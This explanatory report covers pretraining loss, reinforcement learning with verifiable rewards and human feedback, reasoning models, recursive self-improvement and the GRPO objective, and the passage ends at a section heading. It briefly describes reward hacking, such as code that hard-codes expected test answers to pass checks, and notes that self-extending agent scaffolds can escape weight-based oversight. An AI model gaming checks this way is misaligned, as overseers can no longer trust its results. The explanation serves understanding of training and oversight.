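# Reasoning, planning and self-improvement through reinforcement learning in frontier AI

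## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the basic terms

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and for years the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. Their focus began to widen around 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. They still pretrain models, but they now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. They also let models reason for longer before answering, and use existing models for part of the research that goes into later ones.

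### Predicting the next token

Pretraining starts with a very large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

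Pretraining loss measures how badly such a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and do the same for the other tokens. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

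loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.05 to "really" after "I", 0.2 to "like" after "I really", and 0.02 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and the loss is their average, 2.84. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 17, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.

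*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The equivalence comes from information theory, in which an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. The three tokens above would therefore take about 12 bits to store, and a model with a lower loss could compress the same sentence into fewer bits.

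The model must be tested on text it hasn't trained on, because it can memorise its training data. OpenAI uses a fixed set of held-out material from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Comparing companies is harder because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score also depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If a tokenizer makes longer tokens, the model has to predict more text at each step, so the loss per token can rise even though the model is no worse.

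Loss also does not measure the effects of anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. People disagree about how much each stage contributes. Pachocki regards the later methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pretraining, while Mowshowitz thinks a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture. Both views are compatible with Raschka's account, in which pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model use it.

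### Learning from a score

In pretraining the right next token is always available. Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies much less, typically one score for a whole attempt.

A coding model might be trained on the task of writing a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The task comes with a verifier, here a program that runs five unit tests. Each test calls the function on an input and compares the output with the known answer. The model makes eight attempts, or rollouts, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. One attempt returns the middle element without sorting the list, so it fails on 9, 1, 2. Another sorts the list but doesn't account for the two middle elements in a list of even length, so it fails on 1, 2, 3, 4. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to the three attempts that pass every test and 0 to the other five. An update formula then changes the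 model's parameters slightly to make the token choices in the successful attempts more likely. Training repeats this over many tasks. The task, the tools available to the model and the checking code together make up the environment.

Nobody had to write a correct solution for the model to copy. But a reward of 0 does not show which line was wrong, and if all eight attempts fail, there is no success to make more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical survey, treats this as the method's central difficulty and compares it to estimating rare events, since the reward has little noise but positive signals may be very rare.

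When the reward comes from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main areas where such checks exist: mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games that end in a win or a loss. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) allows for rewards that are graded rather than all or nothing, such as a score for how much a model's outline of an object in an image overlaps with the correct one.

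Plenty of what people want from an assistant has no such check. Five tests can settle whether the median function works, but no test settles whether a beginner would find the explanation clear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles these cases by way of a second model. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many such choices, so that it gives a higher number to the answers people preferred. The usual recipe, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) sets out, rests on the Bradley–Terry formula:

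P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a one-point lead for A means a chance of about 73%. The reward model's score then serves as the reward in RL, so no person has to look at each new attempt.

The two kinds of reward fail in different ways. A deterministic checker takes very little compute and returns the same score every time, whereas a reward model only approximates human judgement, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that training tends to exploit its errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the absence of such errors as RLVR's key advantage and lists one remaining failure mode, solutions that pass the check without being correct. This is a large exception, because a function that merely stored the five expected answers would pass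 all five tests and be useless on a sixth list. Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward without doing what the task's designers intended, and it can happen under either method.

Even when a model passes a check without gaming it, the check covers only a narrow part of quality, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends using RLVR to complement human feedback, not replace it. For example, developers can train the same coding model with unit tests to make its functions work and with a reward model to improve how it explains them.

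Many researchers use the word "verifier" for any program or model that checks an attempt. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves it for checkers with a guarantee of soundness, and calls a language model that grades answers a "judge".

### Reasoning, agents and planning

A chain of thought is the text a model writes to itself while working toward an answer. Before it writes the median function, the coding model might note that the list could be unsorted and that a list with an even number of elements has two middle values to average. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the model can build on intermediate results instead of producing the answer immediately. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mainly by RL, to use a long chain of thought before it answers. Inference compute is the computation a trained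 model uses on a task, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Writing a longer chain of thought uses more inference compute, as does making several attempts and choosing among them.

An agent pursues a goal over many steps. It observes the current state, acts by calling a tool or running code, reads the result, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent only when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, not when someone calls it once. The program that provides the loop is called the scaffold, or harness. It holds the instructions, tool definitions, stored memory and stopping rules. When a coding agent's model outputs text such as "run the tests", the scaffold runs them and feeds the error messages back to the model.

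Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering their consequences before taking them. Reasoning, in the sense used for these models, means working toward an answer. Suppose the coding agent has to rename a column in a live database. Finding out which parts of the program read that column is reasoning, because it establishes a fact without changing the database. Deciding what to do in which order is planning. By predicting what each step would do, the agent can see that renaming the column first would break every running copy of the program. It could instead add a second column, copy the data across, switch the program over and delete the old column last.

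In language models, reasoning and planning overlap a lot, because the plan usually appears in the chain of thought and predicting the effect of an action takes reasoning. Even a mathematical proof, which changes nothing in the world, involves some choice about which step to try first. But either can occur without the other. A chess program can plan by searching through possible moves without writing any text, and an agent can reason carefully about each error message without ever looking further ahead than the next command.

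### Longer thinking, self-training, self-editing and recursive self-improvement

People use the word "self-improvement" for several things that have little in common. Chen and colleagues say that terms such as self-refine, self-reward and self-evolve blur the differences, and they classify deployed systems partly by how long an improvement lasts. The coding model can serve as an example for all the cases.

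*Thinking longer on one task.* The model drafts the median function, notices the mistake with even-length lists, and corrects it. This improves the function but leaves the model unchanged. Asked for the same function tomorrow, the model starts from the same parameters and may make the same mistake. This is true whether it spotted the error unaided or a failing test exposed it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) judges whether an agent has improved by what has changed. Even if the corrected function stays in the codebase for years, the agent has improved only if something it will reuse, such as its parameters or its scaffold, has changed too.

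In *training on its own outputs*, a model writes solutions to thousands of programming tasks, a test suite filters out those that fail, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like the remaining ones more likely. The change lasts because later attempts use the updated weights. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a form of this, and in some systems the model also writes the tasks or grades the answers. How much the model improves depends on how well the filter catches errors. For example, if a task asks for a function that computes the median and no test uses an even-length list, functions that handle such lists incorrectly can pass, and the model learns the error.

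Test-time training is a borderline case between longer thinking and self-training. It updates a model's weights while the model is in use, using the current question or session. It can look like longer thinking to a user waiting for an answer, but the weights change, at least for a while.

*Editing its own scaffold.* The coding agent changes the program around its weights but not the weights themselves. After failing on even-length lists, it might add "test empty, odd and even inputs before submitting" to its standing instructions, or write and save a small tool that generates awkward inputs. Every future task then runs with the addition. STOP, an early system of this kind, rewrites a scaffold while the underlying language model stays fixed (*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, 2026). *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that "are the weights frozen?" is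 the wrong question to rely on alone when overseeing a system, because the answer reveals test-time training but not an agent that keeps extending its own scaffold.

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) asks for more than a lasting gain. The improved system must also be better at making the next improvement. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is whatever changes (an output, the model, the scaffold), Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. Say that a script studies the coding model's failures, picks new training tasks and retrains the model, and that after five rounds the share of tasks solved has gone from 60% to 70%. If the script did the same thing in every round, I never changed, and the rise shows repeated optimisation and nothing more. Now let the coding model rewrite the script, so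 that it groups failures by cause before choosing tasks. If the new script gets larger gains than the old one from the same starting model and the same computing budget, the improver has improved.

The same result may also come about less visibly. If the script calls on the coding model itself to suggest changes, a better coding model might make a better improver even though nobody changed the script. Liu and colleagues stress that a model that gets better at tasks does not necessarily get better at producing further improvements, so the second skill has to be measured separately.

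Definitions of RSI vary in strictness. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, summarised in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), calls optimisation within a fixed framework "weak" RSI and reserves "strong" RSI for systems that get better at improving. The unchanged script is weak RSI under this classification but would not count as RSI under Liu and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues are stricter still about what they call open-ended RSI, which has no fixed outside standard. A coding model that rewrote its own training script but was still judged by the same human-written tests would not qualify.

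The companies differ on how much autonomy RSI requires. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. OpenAI uses the term more loosely, and *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs" of it in today's systems. The two usages differ mainly over AI-assisted research, in which models write the code and run the experiments while people choose what to work on. Such research could make each generation of models better at helping to build the next, and so meet a definition like Liu and colleagues', without being RSI in Anthropic's sense.

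## Why AI companies moved toward reasoning

Long chains of thought began as a prompting technique, and companies only later trained models to produce them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. People commonly showed a language model how to handle a new kind of problem by putting a few example questions and answers before the real question. Wei's team added the working to each example, without changing the model's weights, and the model then wrote out its own working before answering. With eight such examples, PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, solved about 57% of a set of school-level word problems, compared with about 18% when the examples gave only the answers. Small models gained little or nothing from the technique, which suggests that a model needed large-scale pretraining to acquire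 the ability before a prompt could elicit it.

A prompt like this gets a model to imitate the form of a worked solution, but it doesn't train the model to prefer working that leads to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning can train that preference, because it rewards the attempts that end correctly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls internal results in this direction from mid-2023, under the name "RLSlow". This is a participant's memory, not a published experiment. If his date is right, OpenAI had these results when GPT-4 was only a few months old and the company had little reason yet to be disappointed with larger pretraining runs.

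### From o1 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 that December. They brought a large gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. For reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, so OpenAI's general-purpose models had gained about three points in seventeen months. o1-preview, released five weeks after that version of GPT-4o, scores 136, and the full o1 scores 143. The scores have error margins of several points, so the three-point gain is uncertain, but the gain from GPT-4o to the full o1 is much larger than the margins.

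The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025 and described how it had trained the model by reinforcement learning. R1 scores 140 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model and released less than a month earlier, scores 133. OpenAI's result therefore did not depend on an advantage unique to OpenAI.

GPT-4.5 followed on 27 February 2025. It was a much larger pretrained model without the reasoning training of o1. Its developers had high hopes for pretraining because, as the machine learning tools company Weights & Biases summarised their thinking, even a small improvement in loss can change a model's behaviour disproportionately. GPT-4.5 became the best non-reasoning model on Epoch AI's index, with 138 points, but o1 was already five points ahead of it. The small reasoning model o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which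 had come out three days earlier, were also ahead by about four points. According to Epoch AI, o1 led the index for a little over three months, the longest lead since GPT-4's, and GPT-4.5 came out in the middle of that period. Many observers concluded that pretraining was yielding diminishing returns.

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. The two rates cover largely different periods, since the non-reasoning series begins with GPT-4 and ends with GPT-4.5. They also combine companies that sped up at different times, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). At first, only OpenAI's models sped up, in 2024. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects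 that large-scale RL on reasoning had the same effect there a year later. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored seven or eight points above the Sonnet released four months before, which makes the delay less clear.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much of the progress since GPT-4 came from better base models. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss to support a proposal for common limits on it. Kaplan replied on 4 December with an article that gives Anthropic's record and both companies' model scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The figures also appear in two news reports, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 and *Anthropic の研究* (2026) by the Japanese site oaoage. The last column of the table adds Epoch's own scores as a check.

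| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

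Each company measures loss on its own code, so an OpenAI loss of 0.904 and an Anthropic loss of 0.279 say nothing about which base model is better. ("Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. From o1 to o3, the score rises another 6.5 points while the loss falls by 0.002. Across Anthropic's three Sonnet models, the score rises 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points lower than o3.

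The AECI column may be biased because, according to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in publicly available configurations. This could distort a comparison between the companies, but it's unlikely to produce the pattern among OpenAI's own models. Epoch's scores show the same pattern and differ from Anthropic's by less than two points for every model in the table.

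Reinforcement learning (RL) may not account for all of the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, because the comparison holds only pretraining loss constant and later differences in training could also have contributed. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on written examples of good answers before they start RL, and they may have had better examples for o1. They also use several kinds of RL, and GPT-4o had already received one of them, RL from human feedback. During the test, o1 wrote a long chain of thought before each answer and GPT-4o did not, so o1 used far more inference compute per question. RL made the long chain useful, and the gain from RL appears mainly when the model is allowed to write one, so these figures cannot be used to separate the effect of RL from that of the extra inference compute.

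Pachocki says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an equally mixed case. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a commentary on Anthropic's published material, notes that the model can answer quickly or think for longer, within a budget the user sets. Anthropic disclosed neither the training data nor the RL recipe. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, does credit large-scale RL for large capability gains that came with almost no change in loss, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). He is in a position to know, but the public numbers don't isolate RL's effect.

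An equal loss also does not prove that two models share a base model. A new base model might be stronger in chemistry or French and still predict OpenAI's code no better than the old one. Some of the difference between GPT-4o and o1 could in principle have come from pretraining improvements that a test on code does not detect. But it would be odd for such improvements to account for 15 points when the improvement that the test did detect, in GPT-4.5, came with only 10.

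GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 10 points, roughly the same margin by which Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer fine-tuning may account for part of the gain, but the table doesn't support the idea that better base models had stopped being useful. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because reasoning models had already gained more.

### What pushed the companies

OpenAI began working on reasoning models because it saw an opportunity, not because GPT-4.5 was poorly received. It had released o1-preview five months before GPT-4.5, and the RLSlow results were older still. OpenAI's early start doesn't explain why reasoning then attracted so much of the industry's effort.

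Many people blamed weaker returns from larger pretraining runs. Some weakening was always part of the theory. Before co-founding Anthropic, Jared Kaplan was the lead author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose main result the programming podcast CoRecursive summarises in the notes to an episode: test loss falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters. For compute C, this means

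loss = a × C^−b

where a and b are constants. The 2020 paper put b at about 0.05. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Each equal improvement costs more than the last, but at a rate that companies could predict years ahead. The law explains why pretraining became expensive. It doesn't explain why companies changed course in 2024 and not in 2022.

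A stronger claim is that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's loss record fits this claim but doesn't prove it. Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the change to reasoning models. That much is now documented, but the reason the loss stayed flat is not. Larger runs may have failed, or OpenAI may have preferred to build cheaper base models of the same quality, which would also be progress. Raschka, who argues that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become "boring" next to RL, would like to see the loss plotted against training compute. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much extra compute reduced the loss.

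A shortage of training text is another common explanation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a December 2024 talk that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. This is plausible, and a company short of new text would have had good reason to consider RL, where a model generates its own attempts. But none of the published loss figures show that a shortage of text caused the flat period, and both companies have since reached much lower losses. If text was scarce, they found ways to use it better or supplement it with synthetic data.

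The evidence about hardware is also indirect. Some outside analysts argue that model size depended more on the machines available for running models than on those available for training them. By their account, systems with enough fast memory to serve models of several trillion parameters became practical only in late 2025, and only for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while OpenAI had to wait for newer Nvidia systems during 2026. A company without such systems could train a huge model but would find it slow and expensive to offer to customers. It would also struggle to train the model by RL, which requires the model to write enormous numbers of attempts.

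Anthropic's training figures weaken the case that progress required giant computers. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explains this by saying that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs. Compute still matters a great deal to Anthropic, which uses it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

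In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI spent about two years before the spring of 2026 failing to scale up pretraining, and cites the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's flat loss record fits this account, but it would fit a deliberate choice of cheaper models just as well. The failures would have given OpenAI a reason to rely on reasoning models once it had them. They can't have been the original reason for its move toward reasoning, because they began around the spring of 2024, well after RLSlow. They also don't explain why DeepSeek made the same move.

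That leaves the relative price of RL, which I would otherwise expect to apply to every company at once.

If a company uses 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining, multiplying its RL compute by ten raises the total cost by about 9%, while multiplying its pretraining compute by ten raises the total almost tenfold. An early investor in RL could therefore make several large jumps in scale for very little money. One outside estimate for 2025 was that extra compute was about thirty times more beneficial after pretraining than during it, but this ratio is a guess, because no company has published the accounts that would confirm it. The low starting point is easier to believe, because RL's share of compute later grew. By July 2025 xAI reported using about as much compute on RL as on pretraining for its Grok 4 model, which would make another tenfold increase in RL expensive.

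This explanation fits the loss table better than the other proposed causes. Together, o1 and o3 gained more than 20 points over GPT-4o without a noticeably better base model, so OpenAI did not have to wait for a new pretraining run to succeed. The explanation applies equally to DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. But the companies' motives remain an inference from their actions and the results.

### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

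The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply after 2025, which suggests that reasoning did not simply take over from pretraining. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month has a loss of 0.732. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.5 for GPT-4 to about 2.1 for the unreleased model.

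Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, excluding the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend.

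The factor of seven is due in large part to how little changed before 2026. A decline of 0.022 a year totals roughly 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was a decline of 0.08. After that step the trend was close to flat, so almost any real improvement would look like a dramatic acceleration by comparison.

The measurement may also be unreliable. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz considers this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out data set is small. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published figures do not correct for longer tokens, GPT-4o's base model was better than its loss suggests, and the flat years were less flat than they appear. This would shrink the factor of seven, but it would not remove the fall during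 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Anthropic's models show a milder version of the same trend. Their loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. An internal model from November 2026 is at 0.225. Techkoll reports that METR sees a speed-up here too, but a less distinct one, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The apparent pace depends heavily on which models are included, since the loss fell by 0.025 between April and November with the internal model and by 0.013 with only released models.

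METR finds no break in capability scores, on either Epoch's index or its own METR Capability Index, at the time OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Models differ in the quality of their base model and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example in a long chain of thought. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so an improvement of either kind raises the score. OpenAI's models could have gained mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and more from better base models in 2026, while their overall scores rose at a steady rate throughout.

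If that is right, gains from reasoning must have slowed while pretraining picked up, because progress should have visibly accelerated if both had been advancing at full speed. But Anthropic's and Epoch's versions of the index, which nearly agree on the models of 2024 and 2025, disagree on the newest ones. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 169.9 on Anthropic's and 162.5 on Epoch's. With a disagreement that large, the lack of a break in one index is weak evidence that progress did not speed up.

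gw suggests that loss may have fallen so fast because OpenAI was catching up, rather than because pretraining research itself had accelerated, and criticises METR for leaving out this explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud appeared almost exactly where METR's line bends. On gw's account, OpenAI first fixed whatever had spoiled its earlier runs. It could then apply two years of ordinary human research at once, and use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime for a few quick increases in scale. The schedule is feasible, since about five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the largest training runs are estimated by outsiders to last three to four months. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat", but does not claim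 that it is certainly true.

The data give it some support. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI took fourteen months to return to a level it had already reached. Anthropic's record has no comparable gap and shows no comparable jump. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, not to help from AI.

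However, catching up with the old trend would not have been enough to reach GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's best loss fell by about 0.017 a year, and extending that line to November 2026 gives a loss of about 0.85, which is far higher. Either failed runs had made the old trend too slow, as gw would presumably answer, or progress really did speed up in 2026. A few more models should help decide between these explanations, because progress would slow again once a backlog of delayed research ran out.

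### Whether reasoning replaced pretraining

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models gained new abilities from later training and longer thinking, while the quality of the base models hardly changed. An outsider could reasonably have said that these methods were replacing improvements to the base model. But during that period OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5, and the loss of Anthropic's models kept falling. In 2026 both companies improved their base models and continued to train them by RL. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, which came from base models that had been trained further.

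The companies therefore shifted their attention and additional spending toward reasoning in 2024 and 2025, but they added RL to pretraining rather than replacing it. Every reasoning model in the table started as a pretrained model, and RL can achieve more with a better base model, much as chain-of-thought prompting worked only on models that were already large.

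## How reinforcement learning trains reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the details of their reasoning training, so the fullest public account of training a large reasoning model comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training cycle that begins when software draws 32 questions with known answers. The model writes 16 answers to each question, each with its own chain of thought, for a total of 512 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a reward. A formula then converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the others at the same question. Training changes the model's weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely, and the updated model starts on the next 32 questions. DeepSeek repeated this cycle 10,400 times to train its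 experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### The policy gradient

Researchers call the model in training a policy and write it π_θ, where θ stands for the weights. The probability that it gives answer o to question q is π_θ(o | q), the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in o. Training tries to maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(o)]

E means the average over questions and over the answers the model might give. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are far too many possible answers. Nor does the verifier's pass or fail show which way to change the weights. The policy gradient gets around both problems:

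∇J(θ) = E[R(o) × ∇ ln π_θ(o | q)]

The term ∇ ln π_θ(o | q) is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer o more likely. Software can compute this direction for any answer the model has written, so it samples some answers, multiplies the direction for each answer by its reward, and averages the results.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. Subtracting a baseline, such as the model's average reward on that question, reduces the noise without changing the estimate's average. It also gives answers that score below the baseline a negative weight, so training makes them less likely.

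Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. The value model has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is hard with a long chain of thought because the model being trained may later discard what it has written so far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no value model because its baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after tuning, so GRPO's main advantages are that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to use.

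### The GRPO objective

For each question, the current version of the model, π_old, writes G answers o₁ to o_G, which receive the rewards R₁ to R_G. GRPO then looks for weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) × Σ { min( rᵢAᵢ, clip(rᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) } ]

where

rᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)  and  Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

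Aᵢ is the advantage. The ratio rᵢ is the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and most implementations compute it token by token. It starts at 1 and changes because developers use each set of answers for several updates. DeepSeek, for example, generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the second batch the model already differed slightly from the one that wrote the answers.

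Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With the usual ε of 0.2, making a token in a good answer more likely stops improving the objective once its probability has risen by 20%, and making a token in a bad answer less likely stops helping once its probability has fallen by 20%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the two terms, the full correction still applies if an update has moved a token in the wrong direction. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for the first RL stage of R1, which hardly restricts increases. It found that low values cut off learning for many tokens and that high ones can make training unstable.

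The last term penalises drift from a reference model, π_ref, usually a frozen earlier copy. DeepSeek estimates the divergence as x − ln x − 1, where x is π_ref(o | q) / π_θ(o | q). This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If an answer is twice as likely as under the reference, x is 0.5 and the divergence is about 0.19. The coefficient β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, controls the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to its starting point.

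If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets only +0.38 and the single wrong answer gets −2.65. GRPO therefore gives the larger advantage, positive or negative, to answers with the rarer result in the group.

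Every token in a correct answer receives the same +1.73, including those in a detour that contributed nothing. The method relies on many answers to even this out, because helpful steps will appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

### Which problems are worth training on

If all eight answers are correct, the mean is 1 and every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, and every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight answers are wrong. In both cases, the group affects the weights only through the drift penalty.

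A problem is therefore useful only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both outcomes is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G:

| Probability of solving the problem | 8 answers | 16 answers | 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | over 99% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
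| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | over 99% |

With small groups, most of the computation spent on very hard or very easy problems is wasted. Problems of medium difficulty yield the most groups that the model can learn from. Larger groups make hard problems usable but require more computation. The right difficulty also changes as the model improves, so a fixed set of problems becomes less useful during training.

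If a model's correct answers are too rare, RL may never begin to improve it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this with puzzles that required a model to apply four text-editing functions in a row. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3% even after 80 million tokens of training. A short round of supervised training on composed examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, on half the token budget.

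### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

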